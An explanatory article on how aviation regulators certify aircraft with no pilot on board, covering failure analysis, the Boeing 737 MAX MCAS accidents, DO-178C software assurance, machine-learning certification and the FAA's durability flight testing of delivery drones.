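# How regulators certify aircraft with no pilot on board, and what carries over to AI agents

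## Aviation certification and the job the pilot did in it

In aircraft certification, a government regulator checks that an aircraft is safe enough to build, sell and fly. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in the European Union it is mainly the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and in China it is the Civil Aviation Administration of China. Their rules developed around aircraft with a pilot on board.

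An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to deal with whatever the designers missed, so regulators have had to decide what evidence to ask for. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets common standards for civil flying, counts any aircraft meant to fly without a pilot on board as unmanned in its guidance to national regulators. People may control such an aircraft fully from somewhere else, or program it beforehand to complete its flight without intervention. It may be a toy weighing tens of grams or a machine weighing several tonnes. The regulators' answers matter outside aviation too, because companies have begun to give high-stakes work to AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions through software tools) without a person checking each action.

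### The approvals an aircraft needs

An aircraft in ordinary commercial service, such as an airliner, needs four separate approvals.

| Approval | What the regulator approves | Who usually holds it | Main US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | The company that designed the aircraft | Part 21, subpart B |
| Production approval | A factory's ability to turn out copies that match the design | The manufacturer | Part 21, subparts F and G |
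| Airworthiness certificate | One individual aircraft | Its owner | Part 21, subpart H |
| Operational approval | Flying by a named operator, in given places and conditions | The airline or other operator | Part 119, with Part 121 or 135 |

These approvals can come years apart. A company can hold the type certificate for a design it has no factory to build, and an airline can own an airworthy aircraft that it is not yet allowed to use for paying passengers.

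The type certificate usually takes the most work. The applicant and the regulator first agree on the certification basis, which is the list of requirements the design must meet. For each requirement, they then agree on a means of compliance, which is the method, often an industry standard, that the applicant will use to show that the design meets it. For example, if the airplane must stay controllable when an engine stops, the means of compliance could be a flight test in which the crew shuts down an engine at a set speed and measures how far the airplane swerves. The applicant runs the tests and analyses, and the regulator issues the certificate if it accepts the results for every requirement. For small airplanes, section 23.2010 of the US rules requires applicants to use a means of compliance that the FAA has accepted, which can be a standard written by an industry committee.

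Most of the certification basis for an airliner or a helicopter already exists as a published set of standards. Drones had no such set, and many of the existing requirements, such as those on seats or the view from the cockpit, make no sense for them. The FAA therefore uses section 21.17(b), which allows it to treat an unusual aircraft as a "special class" and write requirements for it. According to the FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, these criteria must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the standards for other aircraft. Judging equivalence requires discretion because the new criteria and the old standards do not correspond item by item. In November 2020, the agency proposed criteria for ten drone designs, including delivery drones from Amazon, Zipline and Matternet, with a separate notice for each. The criteria were based on durability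 and reliability testing, a US method of certifying low-risk drones through failure-free flight tests of the whole aircraft.

Operational approval starts from a different document, the concept of operations, in which the applicant describes where and how the aircraft will fly and who will fly it. The regulator then sets binding operating limits on such things as area, altitude, weather, weight or the number of aircraft. How much approval an operator needs depends on the job. *Part 119—Certification*, the US rule for air carriers and commercial operators, does not cover crop dusting, aerial photography, fire fighting or patrolling power lines and pipelines, and drones now do several of these jobs.

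According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, the FAA generally requires three elements for safe flight, including a certified aircraft and a licensed pilot. The Academies also describe a belief behind the FAA's approach that if the people on board are safe, the people on the ground will be too. That belief was reasonable when the crew would die in the same crash as people on the ground. It doesn't hold for an aircraft with no one on board, which can crash hard in a field without hurting anyone, or injure a person it lands on even if it comes down softly.

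### What the rules left to the pilot

Several regulations together describe the pilot's job. In the US, most of them are in Part 91, the general rules for operating an aircraft.

The pilot looks out for other traffic. Section 91.113 of the federal regulations, *Right-of-way rules*, requires each person operating an aircraft to keep watch "so as to see and avoid other aircraft" whenever the weather permits, even when flying on instruments. An FAA advisory circular on collision avoidance states that pilots must both observe other aircraft and maneuver to avoid them. A drone has to do this with sensors and software, or with help from the ground. The industry calls this substitute "detect and avoid", which the National Academies list among the basic terms of unmanned flight.

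The pilot judges the weather. Section 91.103, one of the rules that Touring Machine Company's *Responsibility of PIC* tells student pilots to memorize, requires the pilot in command to study all available information before a flight. For any flight away from the home airport, that includes weather reports and forecasts, fuel needs, and the alternatives if the planned flight becomes impossible. Section 91.155 sets minimum visibility for flying by eye. Section 1.1 defines flight visibility as a distance measured forward "from the cockpit of an aircraft in flight", a definition written on the assumption that someone would be in the cockpit.

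The pilot is responsible for responding when something breaks in flight. Section 91.7 requires the pilot in command to discontinue a flight once the aircraft develops an unairworthy mechanical, electrical or structural condition. Design standards also depend on the pilot. Section 25.1309 requires an airliner's systems to warn the crew of unsafe conditions so that they can take corrective action in time, and section 25.143 requires the airplane to remain manageable after a sudden engine failure without exceptional skill, alertness or strength on the pilot's part. Designers could therefore treat a competent human response as one of the safeguards.

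Under Section 91.3, a pilot in an emergency that needs immediate action may break any rule in Part 91 to the extent the emergency requires, and must send the FAA a written report only if it asks for one. Regulators knew they could not foresee every emergency, so they left the rest to the pilot's judgment. This is probably the hardest item on the list to replace, because an automatic system can depart from its normal rules only in ways that its designers thought of or its training covered.

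The pilot also chooses where to land in an emergency. Section 91.119 requires every aircraft, except during takeoff and landing, to fly high enough that if an engine fails it can make an emergency landing "without undue hazard to persons or property on the surface". The rule doesn't specify where to land, so it relies on the pilot to keep looking for a field or an empty stretch of road, and to notice, even at the last moment, if there are people there.

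Finally, the pilot answers for the flight. Section 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* in the eCFR, makes the pilot "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. For US airlines, section 121.533 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) makes the captain responsible for passengers, crew, cargo and airplane, with full control and authority "without limitation". The same section makes an airline dispatcher on the ground jointly responsible for planning the flight and releasing it. Pilots have therefore long shared the job with people on the ground, though the share was small and a captain in the air could always overrule them.

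### Who is left on the ground

People on the ground still monitor and direct most unmanned aircraft, through a radio or network connection called a command link. How much they can do varies widely, and it helps to distinguish four arrangements.

Under Part 107, the 2016 US rule for small commercial drones, a remote pilot may fly only one drone at a time (section 107.35). The pilot or a chain of observers must also keep the drone in sight for the whole flight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The FAA can waive either requirement. The remote pilot still does nearly all of the traditional job, but is worse placed to do it without the sound and feel of the aircraft.

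When one person supervises several aircraft, the aircraft fly themselves and the supervisor steps in if something looks wrong. Each aircraft gets only part of the supervisor's attention, and two may need it at the same time.

In some designs, the supervisor can give the aircraft only high-level commands, such as to turn, climb, slow down or perhaps go home, and software works out how to carry them out. If that software fails, the supervisor has no stick or throttle to use instead. This design is contentious. In an October review of public comments on the FAA's latest drone proposal, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) found that industry groups and numerous operators had warned against prohibiting manual pilot control.

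When nobody can intervene, the aircraft completes its flight as programmed. Under European Union drone rules, only this case counts as "autonomous operation", but people often call drones autonomous even when somebody on the ground could still order them to land.

The arrangements can overlap, since a person who watches ten aircraft may also have only high-level commands for each. They can also change during a flight. Regulators call it a lost link when people on the ground can no longer control the aircraft through the command link. From then on, no one can intervene, even if the drone has a skilled remote pilot. The aircraft needs a fallback, which is whatever the system does, or whoever takes over, when normal operation can no longer continue safely. A fallback is meant to bring the aircraft to a safe state, a condition it can reach and stay in without causing serious harm, such as being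 landed and switched off.

Nearly all approvals so far keep a human operator on the ground. Staff in a control center monitor even the EHang EH216-S, a Chinese passenger aircraft with no pilot on board. Having "no operator to fall back on" is therefore a matter of degree. The operator may be watching other aircraft, have no command that would help, or lose contact when help is needed. Evidence about an unmanned aircraft is hard to weigh without knowing which of these situations it is meant to cover.

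### The FAA's case for relying on technology

In August 2025, the FAA published *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (FAA, 2025), which proposes a new Part 108 for routine low-altitude flights of unmanned aircraft that nobody on the ground can see. Such flights now depend on waivers and exemptions, which DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a patchwork. The U.S. Department of Transportation lists package delivery, agriculture and aerial surveying among the intended uses.

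In the proposal's preamble, the FAA argues that the people who oversee these flights should not need pilot certificates. In a passage quoted by the drone news site DroneXL, the agency writes that the pilot of a conventional aircraft is responsible for the flight's safety from the flight deck. The drone industry has come to rely on technology instead of human intervention, partly because unmanned aircraft "do not carry a responsible person" who could keep the flight safe from on board.

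This is a plausible explanation of how the industry got here, but an incomplete argument for dropping the pilot certificate. The lack of a pilot on board explains why technology has to do the work, but it doesn't establish whether the technology does it well or how qualified the person on the ground should be. Part 107 drones carry nobody, and the FAA still requires a certificate from everyone who commands one.

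The FAA explains in the same preamble that Part 107 manages risk mainly through the remote pilot's knowledge of the regulations, and less through the reliability of the particular drone. Part 108 would reassign most of the pilot's functions to technology, so more of the evidence that a flight is safe would have to come from the aircraft. Instead of a type certificate, the proposal would use what FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes as airworthiness acceptance, in which the manufacturer declares that its design meets standards the FAA has accepted.

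Legal responsibility would move to the company that operates the drones, and an operations supervisor there would be "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" safe operation. Section 91.3 uses almost the same wording for the pilot in command, but the supervisor would not fly the drones and might not be watching them.

Part of the duty to avoid collisions would also move to other pilots. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would in some circumstances have to give way to drones, except around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. This proposal drew enough concern that the FAA reopened public comments on it in January 2026. The final rule was still under White House review on December 3, 2026, four days before Congress's deadline,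 so its terms may still change.

A regulator can reassign responsibility and change who has to give way to whom by changing the law, but someone or something still has to do the rest of the pilot's work: notice other aircraft, turn back from bad weather, cope with a motor failure and find a place to land that is clear of people. For each of these tasks, what now does the pilot's part, and what evidence is there that it works?

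## Failure analysis and software assurance when no pilot can step in

Much of the safety evidence for an airliner is an analysis, done before the first flight, of what could break and how bad that would be. Section 25.1309 of the US rules requires this analysis for the systems and equipment of large airplanes. Europe has a matching rule, and regulators have adapted the method for larger unmanned aircraft. The applicant lists what could go wrong, grades each outcome by severity, sets a maximum probability for it, and shows that the design stays below that limit. Pilots come into the analysis at almost every step, so an applicant can't adapt it to an aircraft with no pilot on board just by removing the references to them.

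### Grading failures by severity

The work starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers take each function of the airplane, such as braking or showing the airspeed, and ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. The outcomes are called failure conditions. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one accepted way to comply with section 25.1309, divides them into five classes.

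| Class | Effect on the airplane and the people in it | Effect on the crew | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
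| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too much work or distress to perform reliably | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, normally with loss of the airplane | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in a billion |

No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however rare that failure is. The FAA counts any group of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so the failures of two flight computers that share a power supply may count as one. A low calculated probability isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA treats the numbers as an aid to engineering judgment, and because nobody knows component failure rates precisely, it may accept a result up to three times the limit in the two strictest classes.

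These classes fit an unmanned aircraft badly. Whether a failure is minor, major or hazardous depends partly on how hard the crew has to work, which means little when software does the work. Loss of the aircraft is also a poor measure of harm when nobody is on board. A regulator has to redefine the classes by harm to people on the ground and in other aircraft.

### Where one in a billion comes from

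The strictest limit goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were working on the certification of Concorde. By the FAA's account, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the airplane's systems. System faults of all kinds should therefore cause no more than one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

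10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because airplanes designed this way have had an acceptable record. It doesn't regard the number as a target for accident rates.

The inputs were rough figures for crewed airliners of that period. A regulator could reasonably defend a looser or tighter limit for an unmanned aircraft, depending on how many people it might hit and how many different faults could cause that.

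### A fault tree with and without the pilot

Engineers check a design against its limits from two directions. A failure modes and effects analysis starts with each part and works out what would happen if it failed. A fault tree starts with a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The probabilities multiply when several independent failures must all occur, and roughly add when any one of them would be enough.

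Suppose that a fault in the flight controls puts an airplane into a dive once per million flight hours, and that the pilot fails to recover once in a thousand such dives. A crash needs both:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This design just meets the limit for a catastrophic condition. Without the pilot, every such fault ends in a crash, and the crash rate is a thousand times the limit. The designers can make the fault a thousand times rarer, which is usually very hard, or they can add an automatic recovery function that fails no more than once in a thousand times it is needed.

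The recovery function must also be independent of the fault. Suppose that one fault in a hundred disables the recovery function as well, perhaps because both depend on the same sensor. The crash rate is then:

10⁻⁶ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

That is eleven times the limit, even though the recovery function still meets its own target whenever the fault leaves it working. Making the recovery function perfect would barely help, because the shared failures alone would cause one crash per hundred million hours. The design would meet the limit of one crash per billion hours only if fewer than one fault in a thousand disabled both. The rule against single failures would bar the design in any case, because one sensor failure could bring the aircraft down.

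A common-cause failure is one event that disables several safeguards assumed to fail independently. The FAA lists many possible sources, including a localized fire, leaking fluid, a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and a mistake in the requirements. It describes three kinds of study to find these sources. Engineers go through the airplane zone by zone to see which neighboring parts could damage each other. They study outside events, such as a bird strike or lightning, that could hit several systems at once. They also check whether supposedly independent parts share a design, manufacturing or maintenance error.

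A recovery function can also break unnoticed, because it does nothing until it is needed. The FAA therefore limits how long such a hidden failure may last. Under one accepted method, the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks must not exceed one in a thousand. A recovery function that breaks once per 10,000 hours would need a check at least every ten hours. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring or self-tests to scheduled maintenance at long intervals. This suits drones, which can test themselves before each takeoff.

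### How much credit the crew gets

Real safety assessments seldom assign the pilot a probability of failure, such as one in a thousand. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Instead, an applicant whose design relies on the crew has to show that the airplane will give the necessary warning, and that the crew will recognize it and can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. Pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists judge this, using simulator or flight tests if the situation is complex. If they find the warning recognizable and the workload acceptable, the analysis can assume the crew will respond successfully, which in effect sets the pilot's probability of failure to zero.

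The circular allows this credit only if the response does not require exceptional skill or strength and crew action does not substitute for proper system design. But the FAA's eleven principles of fail-safe design include failure warnings and crew procedures, which protect people only if someone responds.

An automatic replacement for the pilot gets no comparable credit. Because it is part of the aircraft's equipment, its designers have to estimate how often it fails, justify its software and look for causes that could both produce the original fault and disable the replacement. They need evidence for a capability that designers of crewed aircraft could often establish by expert judgment. The Boeing 737 MAX suggests that the standard for crewed aircraft was too generous, though drone makers might call the difference a double standard.

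### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Each airplane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. On both accident flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

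The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had graded mistaken activation of MCAS as a major condition in normal flight. Boeing based this grade on the assumption that the pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull back on the controls and use the trim switches to relieve the force. If the problem continued, Boeing assumed they would carry out a procedure from memory that included switching off the electric trim.

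The grade then shaped the design. A single failure is allowed to cause a major condition but not a catastrophic one, so Boeing's optimistic view of the pilots made one sensor look sufficient. Indonesia's accident investigators drew this connection in their final report on the first crash. They also found that Boeing's assumptions about the crew had been consistent with industry guidelines at the time, even though they led to the wrong grade.

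The company had tested its assumption in a simulator, but the Safety Board found that these tests reproduced only the unwanted nose-down movement, not the false sensor reading behind it. In a real airplane, the same reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and can trigger alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to find the actual problem among several misleading signs.

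A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds.

Three crews are known to have faced the fault in service, and one of them recovered. That crew was flying the Indonesian airplane the evening before it crashed, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and switched off the electric trim. Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of this procedure before the second accident. The crew of that flight also switched off the electric trim, but the airplane was flying too fast for them to move the trim by hand. Three cases are too few to estimate a recovery rate, but they fit poorly with an analysis that assumed crews would recover.

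Congress responded with a certification law in 2020. Under that law, the FAA's 2024 circular puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them. Applicants also have to consider what happens if the crew responds late or never responds.

In each accident, one bad sensor both caused the dive and confused the pilots who had to stop it. A designer of an unmanned aircraft who replaces the pilot with software can easily recreate this dependence by connecting the recovery function to the same sensors as the system it is supposed to correct.

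### Software assurance under DO-178C

Fault trees work best for parts that wear out or break at random, because engineers can measure how often that happens. Software doesn't wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. Two computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment, so a second copy adds no protection against such mistakes.

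Testing can't find every mistake. The FAA notes that a complex system may have too many possible states to test, or that it may be impossible to list them all. It therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned work throughout development to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The amount of work depends on how severe an error's consequences could be.

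For software, the usual means of compliance is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued the same text as ED-12C. The standard's five levels correspond to the severity classes.

| Level | Worst condition the software could cause | Objectives to meet | Structural coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision shown to affect the outcome by itself |
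| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision tested with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement run at least once |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

At the stricter levels, developers must trace every software requirement through more detailed requirements to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, because code that serves none may do something nobody asked for.

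Structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose a drone must release its parachute if its motors have stopped and it is more than 30 meters up, but the programmer types "or" instead of "and". A test in which both conditions are true runs the statement and releases the parachute as expected, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a test in which the parachute stays packed. If the tester makes both conditions false, the faulty code passes again. Level A requires tests in which only one condition is true. In one of them, the faulty code releases the parachute while the motors are still running, and the tester finds the mistake.

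When the tests don't run some of the code, developers have to explain why. They may have forgotten a test, left out a requirement or written code that serves no purpose. Coverage analysis therefore checks the requirements and the tests as well as the code.

Meeting the level A objectives gives regulators grounds to believe that the developers have removed the errors that matter, but it doesn't demonstrate that a program will fail less than once in a billion hours. Code that meets the objectives can also implement a bad requirement perfectly. MCAS, for example, did what its designers had specified. The work is also expensive, which is one reason the FAA relies on flight tests for low-risk drones instead of reviewing their software development.

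### Why a trained neural network breaks the chain

Several of the pilot's tasks, such as spotting other aircraft or checking a landing site for people, are hard to program by hand, so developers increasingly use neural networks for them. A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers the network multiplies by, called weights, until the outputs match a large set of examples.

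The program that does a neural network's arithmetic can be short, and developers can trace it to requirements like any other software. But whether the drone recognizes a person depends on the network's weights, which may number in the millions. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why the weights are hard to trace, from the position of three manufacturers, Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. People cannot interpret individual weights, so no one can point to the ones that implement a given requirement. The detailed requirements are also missing, because the intended behavior comes from the training examples instead of written statements of what the system shall do.

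Structural coverage also stops being useful. Every input exercises all of the network's artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. A drone maker might train a network on thousands of pictures of people standing up and none of people lying down. The coverage report would show no problem, because the defect would be in the data, which DO-178C gives developers no method for examining.

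Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that trained networks are not random, since they respond consistently to similar inputs. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its working group on artificial intelligence, instead attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues' account is more convincing for a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The harder problem is predicting what such a network will do with an input unlike anything in its training data.

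Developers train a neural network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on a small computer on board the aircraft. The conversion can change the network's behavior slightly, so test results for the original may not hold for the converted version.

### What regulators have put in place

The joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, first assessed how far the old standards fell short. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* presents the resulting gap analysis, published in 2021, as a list of concerns that any future means of compliance would have to address. Regulators accept the analysis but have responded to it in different ways.

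The FAA is working from individual projects. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* contains principles but no detailed certification rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants to use existing processes wherever they still work and to begin with less critical functions. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and will start with the fixed kind. It also considers drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights suitable for gaining early experience.

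One of those early projects was a Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company documented the network's design, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed to a means of compliance written for this case. The usual assurance requirements still applied in full, but the network was a level D function and the pilot could ignore its advice. The project shows that the FAA can accept this kind of evidence when an error would have little effect, but it doesn't show how much more the agency would require for a network that steers the aircraft.

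EASA, the European regulator, started with general guidance. Its concept papers add "learning assurance", the equivalent of development assurance for systems that learn from data. Applicants have to show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, keep records of how they produced each version of the model, and test it on data they did not use for training. They also have to quantify how well the model's performance will carry over to new inputs, and show that converting the model for the onboard computer hasn't degraded it. If they later change that computer, they must determine which evidence they need to produce again.

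The scope of the guidance depends on the human role. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes Level 1 as AI that assists people. At Level 2, people and AI work together, and the AI may make decisions or act automatically under human oversight. Level 3 covers operations with little or no real-time human intervention, including most of the unmanned flights that raise the hardest questions.

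| Document | Latest status | Learning methods | Uses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Fixed models first | Less critical functions first |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 | Supervised learning, completed before use | Levels 1 and 2, excluding software at assurance levels A and B |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds Level 3 |
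| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Joint standard ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due by December 31, 2026 | Separate report on reinforcement learning due in 2027 | Assurance levels C and D |

In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct answer. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in examples without answers. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, with a score for good results. Developers often use it to teach machines to steer or maneuver.

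EASA drew up NPA 2025-07, the first step from guidance to regulation, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency still had to respond to the comments and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

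Level 3 is still at the concept paper stage. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and said that the new applications could include operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The document, which the agency called a "vector of exploration", is not a means of compliance that an applicant could use.

The limits on assurance level may be a greater obstacle than the limits on human role. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by EASA's Southeast Asia representative, Waller, lists detect and avoid for drones and the detection of obstacles on a delivery pad among possible uses. Under the airliner classes, a fault that could kill one person on the ground would be hazardous, and the software would need level B. A fault that could cause a collision with a passenger aircraft would be catastrophic and require level A. The joint standard covers neither level,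 and EASA has said it will not initially accept machine learning at either. A network could perform these tasks only if something else kept its errors from causing that harm. One candidate is a run-time monitor, a simple, separately verified component that overrides a complex one when a limit is about to be crossed.

### Disputes over the new standards

The joint standard is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to public comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE now gives the end of December. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was already worried that the standard would come too late for its rulemaking. EASA also insisted that the standard continue to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, and that it draw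 on a wide range of practical cases.

Manufacturers also worry that if the FAA and EASA set different requirements, a company will have to certify the same network twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues think the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They want both agencies to endorse a single standard, as the agencies did with DO-178C. They work for companies that would benefit, but their argument about cost is sound, and it applies more strongly to a small drone maker than to Airbus.

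Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable because people cannot inspect how they work. EASA's guidance partly addresses this objection. It requires explanations suited to their users, so an engineer investigating a fault gets different information from a pilot deciding whether to follow advice. Where full insight into a model isn't possible, EASA expects additional safety measures. Explanations shown to a pilot don't help when there is no pilot on board, so safety at Level 3 depends more on those additional measures.

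According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model and then show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the likely size of the model's errors, the confidence in that estimate, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs.

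For decades, the FAA has accepted process evidence for conventional software, where the process ends in code that an inspector can read and trace to a requirement. But a careful team can follow every step of a learning process and still produce a network that misses people lying down, and no inspector will find that flaw by reading the weights. Tests of the finished system's behavior give more direct evidence, provided that they include the situations that matter.

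## Flight testing as proof of reliability

The FAA certifies low-risk drones through durability and reliability testing. The applicant must fly the finished aircraft for an agreed number of hours, in all the conditions for which it wants approval, without a serious failure. It doesn't have to calculate failure probabilities or follow a prescribed software development process. Such a test can support a modest claim about reliability, but it can't come close to showing that an aircraft meets the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The obstacle is statistical, so more careful testing doesn't remove it.

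### The test the FAA set for Amazon's drone

Amazon's MK27-2 is an electric delivery drone that weighs up to 89 pounds, takes off vertically and cruises at up to 60 knots (about 110 km/h). Amazon applied for a type certificate in October 2017, and the FAA published the final requirements more than four years later in *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022). The MK27-2 is a fair example of the method because the FAA set nearly identical criteria for the 53-pound Wingcopter 198 US in a Federal Register notice in March 2022.

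"Low-risk" here describes how much harm one crash could do, not how often the drone crashes. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), an industry standard written around the FAA's method, lists the conditions a drone must meet to qualify. It must stay within 400 feet of the ground, keep away from open-air crowds and known icing, and have a command link through which a pilot can act. Its kinetic energy may not exceed 25,000 foot-pounds, about that of a family car at 15 miles per hour. The MK27-2 has roughly 14,000 foot-pounds at its top cruising speed.

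The concept of operations determines how long the test lasts. Amazon had to describe the intended flights, weather, airspace and surroundings in enough detail for the FAA to set the extent of testing and the operating limits. A drone that sprays crops in the countryside needs fewer test hours than the same drone delivering packages in a city. The FAA first proposed tying the test to the maximum population density under the flight path, but dropped the idea because density figures count residents. They may overstate how many people are under a city route that follows an empty greenway, and miss the daytime workers in an industrial area where nobody lives.

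Neither the criteria nor the ASTM standard specifies the number of flight-test hours. The FAA sets it with each applicant in a document called an issue paper. One commenter called the link between hours and surroundings one of the most fundamental requirements and asked for details so that all applicants would be treated equally. The FAA replied with the comparison between farm and city but gave no formula, so outsiders can't work out what failure rate a certificate represents.

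The test has to cover the whole flight envelope, meaning all the speeds, weights, altitudes and weather in which the drone may fly. The FAA lists 13 factors, including wind, temperature, battery capacity, route complexity and the number of aircraft per pilot, and requires testing the most adverse combinations. Even with only two settings per factor, there would be 8,192 combinations, so engineers have to judge which are worst. The FAA's 2020 guidance, which ASTM reproduces, names four of these combinations. In one, the drone flies at its lightest, badly balanced, in the strongest wind and gusts it is meant to handle.

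Several rules stop a manufacturer from making its drone look better than it is. The tests may not require exceptional piloting skill or alertness, because an expert who rescues the drone from a bad situation would hide a flaw in the design. The FAA wants pilots of average skill, not people with thousands of hours of experience. The control station and other ground equipment may be no better than the minimum that customers will be allowed to use. Mechanics may do only the maintenance in the manual, on the manual's schedule. Before testing, the drones must go through the roughest shipping and handling they would meet in service.

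Once an individual drone has begun testing, the applicant must report every flight it makes. Four outcomes count as failure: loss of control, loss of containment (leaving the permitted area), an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area, and "loss of flight". Loss of flight covers any flight the drone can't complete as planned, including one that ends under a parachute outside the recovery area, so a drone can fail the test without endangering anyone.

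### The dispute over software

Some of the 27 people and organizations that sent the FAA comments on the Amazon proposal thought it required too little information about how the drone worked inside. EASA suggested that Amazon should have to set system requirements or follow a structured development process for critical software. Two individuals wanted the FAA to require DO-178C. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, asked for the failure analysis in section 25.1309.

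The FAA turned down all of these proposals. It intended to evaluate the drone as a whole system and did not want to examine the software process in such detail. It reasoned that passing the tests would give confidence that the components were safe enough for a low-risk aircraft. Amazon could use DO-178C if it wished. The FAA considered the conventional failure analysis inappropriate for such a small, simple aircraft. It kept three software requirements: Amazon had to test all software that could affect safety, control every change to it, and record defects.

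This answer is stronger than it may look, because compliance with DO-178C wouldn't have given the FAA a failure rate either, whereas a long test without failures puts an upper limit on one. But flight testing is a poor way to find a mistake that takes effect only in rare circumstances. Suppose the navigation software mishandles February 29. A test program that runs from spring to autumn never includes that date, however many hours the drones fly, and every drone in the fleet then fails on the same morning. Engineers who trace requirements through the code might find the mistake. The FAA's case for testing the whole system is convincing for faults that appear fairly often, but weaker for a rare fault that could bring down many drones together, because the harm from one crash is then the wrong measure of risk.

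EASA also asked about equipment that a successful flight never uses, such as an emergency recovery system. The FAA replied that the testing would show only that such equipment doesn't disturb normal flight. A thousand deliveries completed without deploying a parachute provide no evidence that it would open. Separate demonstrations, in which testers deliberately cause a failure or cut the command link, provide some of the missing evidence.

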